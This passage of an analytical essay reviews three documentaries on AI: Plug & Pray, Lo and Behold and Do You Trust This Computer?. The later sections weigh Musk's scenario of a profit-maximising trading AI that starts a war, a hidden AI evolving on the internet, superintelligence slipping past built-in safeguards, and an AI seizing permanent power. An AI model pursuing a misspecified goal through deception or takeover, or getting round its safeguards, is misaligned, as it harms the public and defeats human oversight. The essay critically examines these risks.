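That opinion is easy to detect. Baute notes in the school guide's review that Weizenbaum listens to Bach at home and talks about life and death in a boat on the river Spree, while the researchers mostly appear in bare offices and laboratories, in cold colours. The scenes in Genoa show Giorgio Metta enthusiastically explaining iCub, a European project to build a robot that can learn, and the institute's computer crashing. The guide's worksheet asks pupils to watch for the difference in how the film stages Weizenbaum and the researchers.

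Weizenbaum says in the film that the AI scene has always been full of megalomania, and he speaks of "so-called" artificial intelligence. In one scene he tells an audience, "Man is not computable," a line Cassady quotes in *Plug and Pray*, a review for Video Librarian. According to Elevate's synopsis, *Plug & Pray*, he considers it a disastrous error to believe that science can grasp nature completely and that nature is therefore computable.

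Kurzweil repeats his forecasts about human-level machines and nanobots. He remarks with a smile that people update their software every few months but have had no update themselves for thousands of years. He also compares the brain to a hard disk that keeps losing data and should have a backup. Hutter answers with a passage from the cultural historians Christina von Braun and Inge Stephan, who point out that scientists have compared the brain to an electrical grid, a telegraph network, a computer and the internet, depending on the technology of the day. This is a good reason not to base hopes of immortality on the hard disk comparison, though it doesn't prove the comparison wrong.

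Kurzweil's best reply to his critics is that people have always exceeded their natural limits. Hutter concedes the point, and it does answer those who object to longer lives simply because they are unnatural, since spectacles and vaccines are unnatural too. But Weizenbaum's moral claim was about responsibility, and we can't learn from the history of medicine whether a computer should sentence people to prison.

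Hiroshi Ishiguro, who runs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University, has built a robot double of himself. He wants humanlike robots to help care for the sick and the elderly, and to look after children. When Schanze asks about the character of robots and their possible place in society, Ishiguro says that Japanese culture attributes a soul even to stones. Cassady takes this to explain why the idea of artificial life causes little anxiety in Japan. That may be right, but one engineer's remark is weak evidence about a whole country. The belief also gives little reason to trust robots in particular with children, since it applies equally to stones.

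Ishiguro then turns the question on people, asking, "Who has a will?" If humans have no free will, a robot's lack of one can't distinguish it from them. This is a serious challenge to Weizenbaum, but it doesn't remove the difference in responsibility. Courts hold people responsible without settling whether they have free will, because people can give reasons for what they did and change their behaviour when others blame them. Ishiguro also makes robots and people equal by lowering our view of people, which is the change in self-image that Weizenbaum feared.

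Metta's project and the work of Minoru Asada, another professor at Osaka, bear on a different part of the argument. If understanding comes from experience, a robot might gain it by having a body and learning as a child does. In 1976 Weizenbaum allowed that learning machines might become intelligent, but he thought their intelligence would remain alien to human concerns, because a robot doesn't grow up in a family or fear death. Asada speaks of humans and robots as two "species" that may merge, so he too seems to think they start out different.

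A robot that lifts a patient out of bed spares a nurse's back and makes no judgment about the patient's life, but one that keeps a lonely patient company is closer to ELIZA, since it works only as long as the patient thinks it cares in some way. Hutter complains that Schanze doesn't separate useful aids like the lifting robot from the larger questions about what a human being is.

### Robots for war

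Weizenbaum had disliked MIT's military connections since the 1960s, although he acknowledged support from the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency in his own ELIZA paper. In the film, he objects to researchers who take military money without asking what their work is for.

DOK.fest München's *Plug & Pray* mentions prototypes of intelligent military vehicles that couldn't find their way through a cornfield. But Cassady reports that the military expected to be able to deploy combat robots and drones widely by 2030. Schanze told Stiletto in an interview for the school guide that, if one believed the Pentagon's representatives, machines that make decisions in war were only a matter of time.

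These weapons are perhaps the clearest case for Weizenbaum's moral claim. Engineers can answer the objection about the cornfield by building a better vehicle, but the objection that a person should be responsible for each decision to kill would remain however much they improved it.

Schanze doubts that laws can keep scientists within ethical limits, and prefers that they limit themselves. The best formula he had found was a pledge by students in the Pugwash movement, an organisation of scientists concerned about weapons. The students promised to use their knowledge for the good of humanity, whatever the effect on their careers. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had criticised such appeals to scientists' consciences in a 1980 review of Weizenbaum's book. He thought that the danger lay in the global distribution of power, and that these appeals distracted from it. The film's military material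 seems to support Lem, since a defence ministry can usually replace an engineer who refuses to work on a combat robot.

### Weizenbaum's death and the film's reception

Weizenbaum died on 5 March 2008 in Gröben, near Berlin, aged 85, while Schanze was still making the film, so he couldn't reply to anything the researchers told Schanze afterwards. Baute thinks viewers can see the film as a very affectionate portrait of him, and Frankfurt-Tipp's review, *Plug & Pray*, describes the end as a little moving. The affection is understandable, but it makes the contest less equal because his opponents get no such sympathy.

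Two years before his death, Weizenbaum wrote a last program, New Eliza. It used Skype and a digital answering machine to let callers discuss artificial intelligence with a "simulated Joe".

Reviewers disagreed about the film's fairness, much as they had over *Transcendent Man*. The German film rating board, FBW, praised Schanze for avoiding the usual one-sided horror scenarios and gave the film its top rating. *Variety*, quoted in The Cinema Guild's US marketing for the film, called it "refreshingly open and nonjudgmental". Baute found the film easy to follow but sometimes superficial, because the editing reduces hard questions to a conflict between naive scientists and a thoughtful critic. The online magazine Telepolis also accused Schanze of making the researchers look unreflective. Schanze answered in the DVD extras that they had all seemed completely absorbed in their work and never had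 any time.

Hutter makes the more original complaint that Schanze's sweeping approach helps the researchers. The film mixes military research, useful aids and the merging of humans with machines in one generally negative picture. A researcher can then pick the point on which he is right, as Kurzweil does with natural limits, and look good. Hutter seems right, because if Schanze had asked Kurzweil who should be responsible for a machine's decisions, the remark about natural limits would not have answered the question.

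Cassady thought that Weizenbaum, next to Kurzweil and Ishiguro, looked like a frail King Canute ordering back the sea. The comparison is kinder than it sounds, because in the medieval story Canute expects the order to fail and gives it to show his flatterers that a king's power has limits.

The film won the Bavarian Film Award for best documentary. Reference works date the award to 2010 or 2011, probably because the ceremony for the 2010 awards took place in January 2011. In 2010 the film also won the jury's grand prize at the Pariscience festival in Paris, best film at a science film festival in La Coruña, and a science communication award in Athens. In July 2011 the University of Würzburg showed it in a law faculty lecture hall and held a panel discussion afterward, as part of a research project on robotics and law.

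## The internet and its machines: Lo and Behold (2016)

Werner Herzog, the German director of *Fitzcarraldo* and *Grizzly Man*, gives AI much less attention than Ptolemy or Schanze did. *Lo and Behold*, his film about the internet, opens at the University of California, Los Angeles, where engineers tried to log in to a computer at Stanford in October 1969. The connection crashed after two letters, so the first message on the network was "lo", which gave Herzog his title.

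The film has ten numbered chapters. Film Comment's *Film of the Week* lists their subjects, which include the internet's early days, its dark side, people who live without it and the ways it might end. One chapter is about AI, and it would take up about ten of the film's 98 minutes if all the chapters were equally long. Herzog also talks to people about robots and self-driving cars when he covers the internet's glories, so perhaps a fifth of the film concerns AI in a broad sense.

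### Robots and cars

According to *CMU Scientists Star in Werner Herzog's Latest Film* (Rea and Spice, 2016), Herzog filmed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in the summer of 2015. There he met Joydeep Biswas, who worked on a team of robot footballers. The players are cylinders on wheels, and their makers hope that robots will beat the best human team by 2050. Biswas is especially fond of Robot 8. When Herzog asks whether he loves it, he answers, "We do love Robot 8."

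In this kind of robot football, cameras above the pitch use the coloured dots to tell the players apart, and a computer beside the pitch does most of the planning. Most of the intelligence that wins the match is therefore outside the robot that Biswas loves. Weizenbaum would have recognised the attachment from ELIZA, but Biswas loves Robot 8 while knowing exactly what it can't do.

Herzog also filmed CHIMP, a four-limbed robot that hangs in the air and moves its arms and legs. In the trailer, someone explains that it is testing its limbs "on its own". In *The Most Terrifying Quotes from Werner Herzog's New Documentary*, Davis (2016) jokes that CHIMP doesn't need us and will soon build itself some friends. But checking its own joints doesn't show much independence, since many printers clean their own nozzles.

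One of the engineers is far more modest about robots. "It'll be great when we have anything resembling the intelligence of a cockroach," he says, in a line quoted by Motherboard. A cockroach can run over rubble, find food and escape from danger in unfamiliar kitchens, and no robot of the time could do all that. The comparison is a less useful measure of AI in general, because some tasks that people find very hard are easier for a computer than walking across a messy room. AlphaGo, for example, could beat Lee Sedol at Go.

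Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's early work on self-driving cars, is more hopeful. He points out that when a human driver has an accident, only that driver learns from it, whereas a robot car can pass the lesson to every other robot car at once, so none of them makes the mistake again. This is a real advantage. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a hundred years of driving, most people will never meet it, but a fleet of 10,000 cars will meet it about a hundred times a year.

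Thrun's claim that the cars will never repeat the mistake is too strong. Engineers first have to find out what caused the accident, and their correction may cause a different one. A faulty correction would also reach every car at once, while a bad human driver controls only one car.

The A.V. Club's *Lo And Behold, even Werner Herzog can’t surf all web culture* notes that the film's self-driving cars also follow a code of ethics like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. This law doesn't help a car that must hit one of two people, because either choice breaks it. Asimov drew many of his plots from the trouble such simple rules cause.

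### The fund that starts a war

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gives the film's best-known warning about AI, in a clip that Fortune (2016) published. He thinks the biggest risk is that an AI will follow the people who set its utility function, not that it will "develop a will of its own". A utility function is a rule that scores every outcome, and the AI chooses whatever it expects to score highest.

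Musk imagines a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI could decide to "short consumer stocks, go long defense stocks, and start a war". Shorting a stock means betting that its price will fall, and going long means betting that it will rise.

Some invented figures show how this could happen without malice. Suppose the fund has $1 billion. An ordinary mix of shares would grow to $1.05 billion on average. A bet on war would turn the $1 billion into $2 billion if a war broke out and $0.9 billion if none did.

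| Plan | Chance of war | Average value of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an ordinary mix of shares | 2% | $1.05 billion |
| Bet on war and wait | 2% | $0.92 billion |
| Bet on war and try to start one | 50% | $1.45 billion |

An AI that ranks the plans by the last column will try to start a war because its owners never told it to count the dead, not because it hates anyone. With these figures, the plan pays off if it has more than about a 14 per cent chance of success.

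The owners could forbid wars, but the AI would then take the next most profitable plan, which might be to sabotage a competitor's factory. They would have to forbid that too, along with everything else they had taken for granted it would not do. A more capable AI makes the problem worse because it finds more plans. A simple trading program with the same goal would never find such plans, so the owners could learn little from years of its good behaviour about what a more capable program would do.

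Musk's description of the danger is slightly off, since the AI he describes follows its owners' instruction rather than their will. They want to be rich in a world at peace, and the instruction left out most of what they wanted.

The example has several weaknesses:

- Musk skips the hardest step. A program that can buy and sell shares can't start a war unless it can also deceive governments or break into military computers.
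- War may be a bad investment. The New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months when the First World War began, and a fund can't collect its winnings from a closed exchange. Regulators would also want to know who had bet on the war. A clever AI might prefer quiet fraud, which would still be harmful but makes a less memorable story.
- An AI that understands people well enough to start a war would also understand that its owners don't want one. This is the most serious objection, but it doesn't remove the danger, because the AI could know what they want and still act only on its score. It has to be built to care about the difference.

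The example also isn't peculiar to AI. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis, 2015), Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who appears in the film, compared thinking machines with governments and corporations, which people also designed to serve them. A company that pursues only its share price may poison a river even if none of its employees wants to harm it. But employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. In Musk's example, the fund has left the decision to a machine, which would do neither unless someone had designed it to.

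After Musk's warning, Herzog cuts to a statue in SpaceX's reception area of a Cylon, one of the murderous robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Herzog remarks that a real attack would be "much more prosaic" than an invasion by such creatures. He is right, though viewers may well remember the statue better than the utility function. Musk gave broader warnings in Paine's film two years later.

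### Can the internet dream?

The film also includes the idea of an AI with a will of its own, which Musk plays down. An internet pioneer, whom Shepherd Express does not name, can imagine AI evolving spontaneously on the internet. He adds that he can't say it hasn't already happened, because such an AI "wouldn't necessarily reveal itself to us".

Nobody can rule out a perfectly hidden AI, since it would look the same as no AI at all. But there are good reasons to think it very unlikely. Evolution needs copies that differ from one another, with some surviving better than others. Computer viruses copy themselves, but the copies are usually identical or vary only in ways their authors planned, and a random change to a program will probably break it. An AI of any size would also use a lot of computing power, and somebody would be paying for it. In *Werner Herzog Wants To Know*, Atkinson thinks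 Herzog should have pursued the question of when the internet's data and analysis might add up to an intelligence; a single follow-up question about how that would happen might have been enough.

Herzog asks his interviewees whether the internet could dream of itself, after quoting the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz as saying that war sometimes does. The quotation may not be genuine, since Herzog invented the line from Pascal that opens his earlier film *Lessons of Darkness*. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Lo and Behold' director Werner Herzog shows he is a fanatical dreamer* says the question "skirts self-parody".

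The question of whether the internet dreams of itself did produce one good answer, from the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, who says that the web is that dream. The internet is the network that carries the data, and the web is a service that Tim Berners-Lee built on top of it and chose not to patent. Zittrain thus turns a question about machine consciousness into a point about design, that an open network lets people make things its inventors never planned. Motherboard notes, though, that the dreaming was done by people and not by the internet itself.

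Herzog's opinions about AI are milder than his narration suggests. When Thrun tells him that robots will one day make films, though perhaps not as good as his, he replies, "Of course not." Cinesnark's list of his lines from the film includes "They cannot fall in love, as we can," presumably about machines. Magzter's *On the intersection of humanity and Artificial Intelligence* introduces an interview in which he says AI could enhance society but might also make us lose touch with what makes us human.

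He told UCLA Samueli Newsroom that the internet is neither good nor bad, because only humans have such qualities. That view is too simple for the internet, which its early engineers designed for a small number of people who trusted one another. As one of those engineers explains in the film, the design has left it open to abuse ever since. The view fits AI even less well. The owners of the fund in Musk's example mean no harm, so better owners would not have prevented the war.

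### A film paid for by NetScout

In 2015 NetScout, a large company little known outside its industry, was changing its public image after buying several other businesses. Its advertising agency, Pereira & O'Dell, suggested a documentary by Herzog. Redding and Hunt report in *The Two Werner Herzogs* that he first refused, saying "No! I do not do commercials." Jim McNiel, NetScout's head of marketing, persuaded him that this would be a serious film.

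The more common account, that the film grew out of a series of shorts, seems more likely than Redding and Hunt's claim that the agency proposed a feature from the start. Motherboard reports that a visit to Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", convinced Herzog that he had enough material for a feature. Adweek's *An Unexpected Journey With Werner Herzog* quotes a letter in which Herzog says that only *Grizzly Man* had outgrown its original purpose in this way. He would have had little reason to write it if everyone had already agreed on a feature.

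It is less clear who shaped the result. Herzog had the final say on editing. NetScout reportedly asked for one change, to remove some especially vile comments by internet trolls, and Herzog agreed. But McNiel told Redding and Hunt that he had devised the ten chapters and the list of interviewees, although Herzog suggested names too. McNiel also said he had to rein Herzog in when the film became too dark. If his account is right, the sponsor had already chosen the subjects and most of the people in the film, so the final say on editing didn't give Herzog much control.

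Redding and Hunt call the film a commercial and complain that critics failed to notice. The complaint is a little unfair, since TheWrap's review described the film as "a Herzogian gloss on a corporate promotional video". A judge at an awards competition run by the advertising magazine *shots* praised it as a rare piece of "long-form branded content".

According to the agency's own award entry on Love the Work, NetScout's target audience did not look at advertisements for internet security, so the agency made a feature film instead. The entry also claims that searches for NetScout rose from 2.5 billion to 25 billion, which would be more than three for every person on Earth. Redding and Hunt give nearly the same figures for media impressions (the chances people had to see the company's name), which is much more believable.

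NetScout sells protection against hackers and network failure, so its sponsorship probably affected the chapters on those subjects more than the material on AI. *Werner Herzog takes on the Internet* (Ivers, 2016) quotes A. O. Scott of the *New York Times*, who thought the film neglected connectivity "as a tool of corporate and state power". This omission suits a company whose products monitor network traffic, but there is no evidence that NetScout asked for it.

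### Reviews

Critics who liked the film mostly liked the people in it. Gray, in *The Future More Vivid*, considered it one of Herzog's best in recent years and admired how often he caught engineers smiling, both proud and embarrassed that their work excited them so much. The Playlist's *Sundance Review* called the film masterful and suggested that *The Terminator* might prove to be modern cinema's most prescient work. That suggestion seems odd, since Musk says in the film that the machines need no will of their own.

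Other critics found the film scattered. The A.V. Club gave it a B-minus and described it as a chain of short documentaries with no central thesis. Brooklyn Magazine's *Werner Herzog Has Logged On* called it "transporting yet still minor" and suggested Herzog could have made a dozen features from the material. TheWrap wanted half as many segments, each twice as long.

Film Comment faults Herzog's interviewing. When he asks a security analyst whether we could be in the middle of a cyberwar without noticing, the analyst says "Sure" and Herzog moves on. His failure to follow up also weakens the material on AI. He doesn't press Musk to explain how a trading program would start a war, and he shows the robot footballers only briefly.

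Reviewers disagreed about whether Herzog is against the technology. Atkinson thinks he is clearly a Luddite, while Gray sees no nostalgia in the film and thinks the future fascinates Herzog. At the end of the film, Herzog returns to Green Bank, West Virginia, where the authorities restrict phone signals to protect a radio telescope, and films local musicians playing bluegrass.

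## Losing control of the machines: Do You Trust This Computer? (2018)

Chris Paine made his name with *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006), about the destruction of General Motors' first modern electric cars. He took the title of his AI film from a message on his phone asking whether he trusted the laptop he had just plugged it into. In the premiere announcement, Cinetic Media and Papercut Films' *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), he recalls realising that his answer was no. In The Pitt News' *Q&A*, he instead says the film began when he read Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligence, found them unlikely, and wanted to know what Hawking was nervous about.

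Both accounts can be true, and together they cover the film's two subjects, the power that companies and governments get from people's data and the possibility that people will lose control of machines. Paine spent a year cutting hundreds of hours of interviews down to 78 minutes.

### The film in order

Papercut Films published a 35-page list of the film's dialogue. Each page covers a little over two minutes of film on average, so the page counts give a rough idea of how Paine divided the time, though they understate the length of scenes with little dialogue.

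| Subject | Pages of the dialogue list | Approximate total | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3–4, 12–13, 24–25 | 3½ pages | 8 minutes |
| Personal data | 5–7, 33 | 3 pages | 7 minutes |
| Jobs | 11–12 | 1 page | 2 minutes |
| Autonomous weapons | 16–20 | 4 pages | 9 minutes |
| DeepMind and superintelligence | 20–24, 35 | 4 pages | 9 minutes |
| Facebook and elections | 29–33 | 3½ pages | 8 minutes |

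The other 16 pages or so explain how machines learn, visit robot laboratories and ask passers-by whether they trust their computers.

Paine starts with the benefits. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who has lost several relatives in car accidents, thinks automation could almost eliminate such accidents. Brian Herman, a doctor, demonstrates a program that applies what it has learned from a million mammograms to a single image. The mood changes with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell once couldn't see how a smarter machine could fail to be better, a view he now considers naive.

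The part on personal data contains several unchecked claims. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, says that no law governs how companies use the data they collect. That was roughly true of the United States, but Europe had had data protection laws for decades and began enforcing a stricter one seven weeks after the premiere. Michal Kosinski, another Stanford professor, says that a printout of one day of humanity's data would reach the sun four times over. His figure of 500 megabytes per person, printed at 3,000 characters a side, would fill a stack of paper about eight metres high. The stacks for seven billion people would together cover less than half the distance to the sun.

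The film spends the least time on jobs. James Barrat, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, expects four million American drivers and seven million data entry workers to lose their jobs. He also introduces Baxter, a factory robot whose maker closed in October 2018, and says it will replace three minimum-wage workers.

The medical scenes also concern losing control, though less obviously. Enrique Jacome, a surgeon, now does most of his hysterectomies with a robot. He performs open surgery only about once a year and admits that he no longer remembers how. As the technology investor Shivon Zilis points out, the robot has very little intelligence, since the surgeon steers it. People can evidently become dependent on a machine with little intelligence simply because it works better than what they did before.

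Later Herman treats a woman with an aneurysm, a bulging artery, in her brain. He gets a coil into it but isn't sure it will stay in place. After agonising for ten minutes he ends the procedure, accepting a risk of perhaps 20 per cent that something will go badly wrong. He suspects that knowing the patient affected his judgment, and says, "I want to be AI in this case." Weizenbaum thought people should keep making such decisions because they understand what is at stake for the patient, but Herman fears that this understanding hindered him. Someone would still have to decide how a program should weigh that 20 per cent against the danger of continuing, and Paine doesn't ask who.

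The film's best real example of machines out of control is the "flash crash" of May 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and about a trillion dollars in share value disappeared within minutes. Nobody in the film mentions that most of the value soon came back. The recovery began after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own software stopped trading in an important contract for five seconds. People had lost control of the trading programs, but the programs had no way around a safeguard that had been built in advance. The worry about superintelligence is that it would understand such a safeguard and could find a way around it.

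Jonathan Nolan, who co-created the television series *Westworld*, is the main speaker in the part on elections. Paine includes a clip of Alexander Nix, the head of Cambridge Analytica, crediting his firm's data with raising Ted Cruz from under 5 per cent support to over 35 in the 2016 Republican primaries. Nix was selling a service, and the rise in support doesn't show that his firm caused it. Nolan hedges with phrases like "if we believe the hype", but still connects the firm with Donald Trump's victory and Brexit. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the firm had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum. Nolan also says a Stanford professor essentially created the firm's software. He means Kosinski, who explains that he described the method in 2013 and warned against it.

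Nolan's more general point doesn't depend on Cambridge Analytica. He says an AI wouldn't have to be very smart to disrupt a society, because people who weren't especially brilliant have done it before. A program designed only to keep people looking at Facebook could spread false stories because they hold people's attention.

### Weapons that need no soldiers

Russell says autonomous weapons keep him awake at night. With ordinary weapons, the size of an attack depends on how many people take part, because a soldier has to carry each rifle and a pilot has to steer each drone. An autonomous weapon doesn't need anyone to carry or guide it, so one person could write what Russell calls "a little program" and launch as many as he could buy. Russell also thinks no country could keep such weapons to itself, so somebody would eventually use them on civilians in large numbers. He concludes that they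 are "by their nature weapons of mass destruction".

The argument about numbers is strong. An attack with 10,000 remotely piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd. If the drones are autonomous, the same attack needs only a program and a warehouse, with no pilots who could refuse.

"By their nature" goes too far, though. An autonomous torpedo that hunts only submarines selects its own targets but could hardly massacre a city. Russell's conclusion fits small, cheap weapons that hunt people. Even these differ from a nuclear bomb, because the attacker has to build and transport every one, and defenders can jam them or shoot them down.

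Weapons of mass destruction are not necessarily an existential risk either. Even if every drone killed one person, an attacker would need about 7.6 billion of them to kill everyone alive in 2018, and would have to get them to every remote island. A virus could spread that far because it copies itself, which drones don't do.

Autonomous weapons could still contribute to an existential catastrophe, for instance by starting a war that becomes nuclear. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes another route, in which the weapons give one person control of an entire army. Dictators have fallen because their soldiers refused to shoot, so an army that never refuses might keep a regime in power indefinitely.

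Peter Singer, a military analyst (not the philosopher), gives a reason to doubt that a ban on such weapons would last. Britain and the United States were horrified when German submarines attacked civilian ships in the First World War, but in 1941 the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Sean Gourley, who runs an AI company, says the American defence secretary has ruled out fully autonomous attack vehicles, and asks what the United States will do when China and Russia deploy them.

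### Two meanings of "existential"

Nobody says "existential" in the film. The journalist John Markoff comes closest when he speaks of "a threat to human existence". Paine uses the word outside the film, for two different dangers. He told The Pitt News about Hawking's "existential threat of superintelligence". In his August 2018 statement for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he again starts from Hawking's use but then applies the word to autonomous weapons, Paine's biggest concern. Musk, by contrast, spends most of his time in the film on superintelligence.

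These dangers need different remedies. An autonomous weapon is dangerous because it obeys whoever owns it, while people might be unable to control a superintelligence at all. A ban on autonomous weapons would not protect anyone from a superintelligence built for medical research. Making AI perfectly obedient would help with superintelligence, but it would also make a murderous dictator's drones more reliable.

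The editing adds to the confusion by mixing up two open letters from 2015. After news clips about the July letter against autonomous weapons, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, says that "this open letter" asks researchers to aim for beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence. That was the message of the January letter.

### Why a machine might not obey

After the letters, Paine takes the viewer to a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute, where Russell warns that AI research is heading off a cliff. He argues that a machine told to cure cancer might choose a method that conflicts with other things people care about. Musk compares humanity to an anthill that builders destroy to make way for a road, without hating ants. His hedge fund example in *Lo and Behold* illustrates the same problem but includes more about how the machine gets its power.

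Russell and Tegmark also answer the objection that the danger is too far off to worry about. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about it the next morning, was annoyed, and soon worked out the principle of a nuclear chain reaction. Russell thinks that three or four breakthroughs of that size might be enough for superintelligence.

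The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is only one case. Physicists have also expected fusion power plants for decades without getting them, and Szilard's idea took nine years to become a working reactor. Tegmark's version of the argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on predicting a date. He says that if learning how to keep AI beneficial will take 20 years, people should start now.

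The film's evidence for rapid progress comes mostly from games. Russell compares DeepMind's game-playing program to a baby that plays 40 Atari games at a superhuman level on the afternoon it is born. The comparison is misleading because DeepMind trained a separate copy of the program for each game, each on the equivalent of about 38 days of play. In the 2015 results, the program also scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

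### DeepMind and Google's servers

Musk says that DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers so that it can save energy in the data centres, and he calls this a possible "Trojan Horse". He argues that because the job requires complete control of the data centres, a small software update would let the AI take over everything at Google and look at anybody's data.

Musk is right that a DeepMind program was controlling something. DeepMind had described an earlier version that used readings such as temperatures and pump speeds to recommend settings for the cooling equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a version that adjusted the cooling directly. The paper's performance graph begins in September 2017, so this version was running before the premiere. But controlling the cooling doesn't let a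 program read or change the files on the servers, as a server's administrator can.

The program also did not have complete control of the cooling. According to Gamble and Gao, it chose new settings every five minutes, and a local system checked them against its own safety limits before applying them. The operators could switch the AI off at any time. Gamble and Gao had an interest in making their employer's system sound safe, but Musk gives no evidence for his version.

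Musk's argument relies mostly on the software update. A program that predicts energy use and water temperature would not start reading email after a small update. Engineers would have to replace it with a vastly more capable program and connect that program to the servers. If they were willing to do that, they could do it without involving the cooling system. The more realistic danger is that a faulty cooling program would let the servers overheat.

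The operators themselves had asked for automatic control, because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Musk doesn't mention this, but it gives his suspicion better support. Gamble and Gao also expected to widen the program's limits as the technology matured. People can give up a great deal of control in small, sensible steps like these without ever deciding to give up all of it.

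### The immortal dictator

Musk's best-known argument comes just before the end. He says that a company or small group with a "god-like digital super intelligence" could take over the world, and then compares the result with ordinary tyranny:

1. A human dictator eventually dies.
2. An AI would never die.
3. An AI ruler would therefore be "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape".

The first premise is true of dictators, but it is less comforting than Musk suggests because their regimes usually survive them. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied what happens after autocrats die in office. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) gives their figures for all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per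 cent. When a death brought down the regime, another autocracy followed 70 per cent of the time. On these figures, only about three of the 79 deaths led to democracy within a year.

Rulers' deaths matter more over centuries. The autocrats in the study had ruled for 16 years on average, so a regime might go through six of them in a hundred years. If it has a 76 per cent chance of surviving each death, its chance of surviving all six is about 19 per cent, and its chance of lasting 500 years is well under one in a thousand. Musk is right that death works against tyranny in the long run, though many subjects will die before the regime falls. The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument on Econlib (2005) that how long a totalitarian state lasts depends mainly on succession, so the most dangerous technology is whatever solves the succession problem.

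The second premise is plausible for software, which can outlive any one computer if someone keeps copying it. But an AI ruler would also need electricity, new chips and repairs. Until robots can do all of that work, the AI would depend on people, who might stop doing it. It would also have to keep the same aims while it learned and changed, or the dictatorship might end without anyone overthrowing it.

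Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could preserve detailed goals perfectly and run institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years. The claim about preserving goals is easier to believe, because digital copies can be exact and comparing several copies exposes an error in any one of them. It is much harder to judge whether an institution could last that long, since no human institution has come close.

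Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because death is only one way to lose power. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and an immortal Hitler would have lost the same war. Musk's argument requires the AI to be undefeatable as well as immortal, which he assumes by calling it "god-like". Gourley supplies part of the missing argument when he says that nobody could unplug a system distributed all over the planet. 80,000 Hours also cites surveillance that makes resistance impossible to organise, and military advantages that nobody can match.

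An AI that strong would be almost impossible to escape from its first day in power, and because it would be immortal, people could not hope to outlive it. This would be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense even if it killed nobody, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of a permanent totalitarian regime below 1 per cent, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified.

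Musk is also unclear about who the dictator would be. He begins with a small group of people who use an AI to take over the world and ends with the AI itself in charge. His remedy, to "democratize" AI so that no single group has it, helps against a small group but could make matters worse if the danger is the AI itself, because each additional developer might lose control. If ten developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent.

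Musk's colleagues at OpenAI, the AI laboratory he had co-founded, had already used a version of the argument against him. In 2016, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he complained to them about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied to his demands for control of a new company, writing that they too feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. OpenAI (2024) published the email during a lawsuit with Musk, so it had a motive for choosing one that made him look bad. The objection is still a good one, because Musk's argument against an AI dictator applies to him as well.

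Musk's other remedy is for people to merge with AI, because otherwise they will "be left behind", and Kurzweil says something similar in the film. Nolan was less keen. GeekWire reports that when he shared a stage with Musk that March, Nolan said he was keeping his brain "air-gapped", the term for a computer with no connection to a network.

### Reviews and Paine's reply

Most reviewers thought Paine had tried to cover too much. Noel Murray, in the Los Angeles Times' *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case*, found the film engaging and alarming but "breezy to a fault", since the speakers only had time for the basics. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, "Do You Trust This Computer?"* compared the film's depth to that of the Sunday papers. The reviewer regretted that the film didn't seriously discuss Silicon Valley's lack of diversity or how far the economy favours the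 wishes of rich men like Musk.

MaryAnn Johanson, the critic behind FlickFilosopher, made the most precise criticism. In *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, she complains that Paine seems to conflate a superintelligence that cares nothing for people with the abuse of personal data by firms like Cambridge Analytica. She sees a connection, because an AI could use the same data to manipulate us, but thinks the film never quite makes it. She also thinks the subject could fill a television series, and praises the history of the submarine.

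Nonfics called the film a useful introduction that would soon be out of date, and wanted more scenes that follow a person through a story. The reviewer added that the proposed weapons ban passes quickly in the middle of the film, so viewers will probably assume it has no chance. The point is fair, since Paine ranked these weapons first among the dangers.

Paine ends the film with a message on a black screen that AI is a multi-billion dollar industry "with almost no regulations". Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI*, a review for the technology site Motherboard, asks why he didn't raise this with the industry leaders he interviewed, several of whom had business interests in the answer. The reviewer also rejects Kaplan's remark that machines are "natural psychopaths", misquoting it as "sociopaths". The reviewer argues that a trading program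 is ruthless because its owners want profit, so its ruthlessness isn't natural. This is right about the trading program, but it doesn't refute Russell's example, in which the owners want to cure cancer.

Some reviewers were kinder. In Film Threat (2018), Alan Ng gave the film eight out of ten and found everyone in it credible, but also noted how effectively it "plants the seeds of paranoia".

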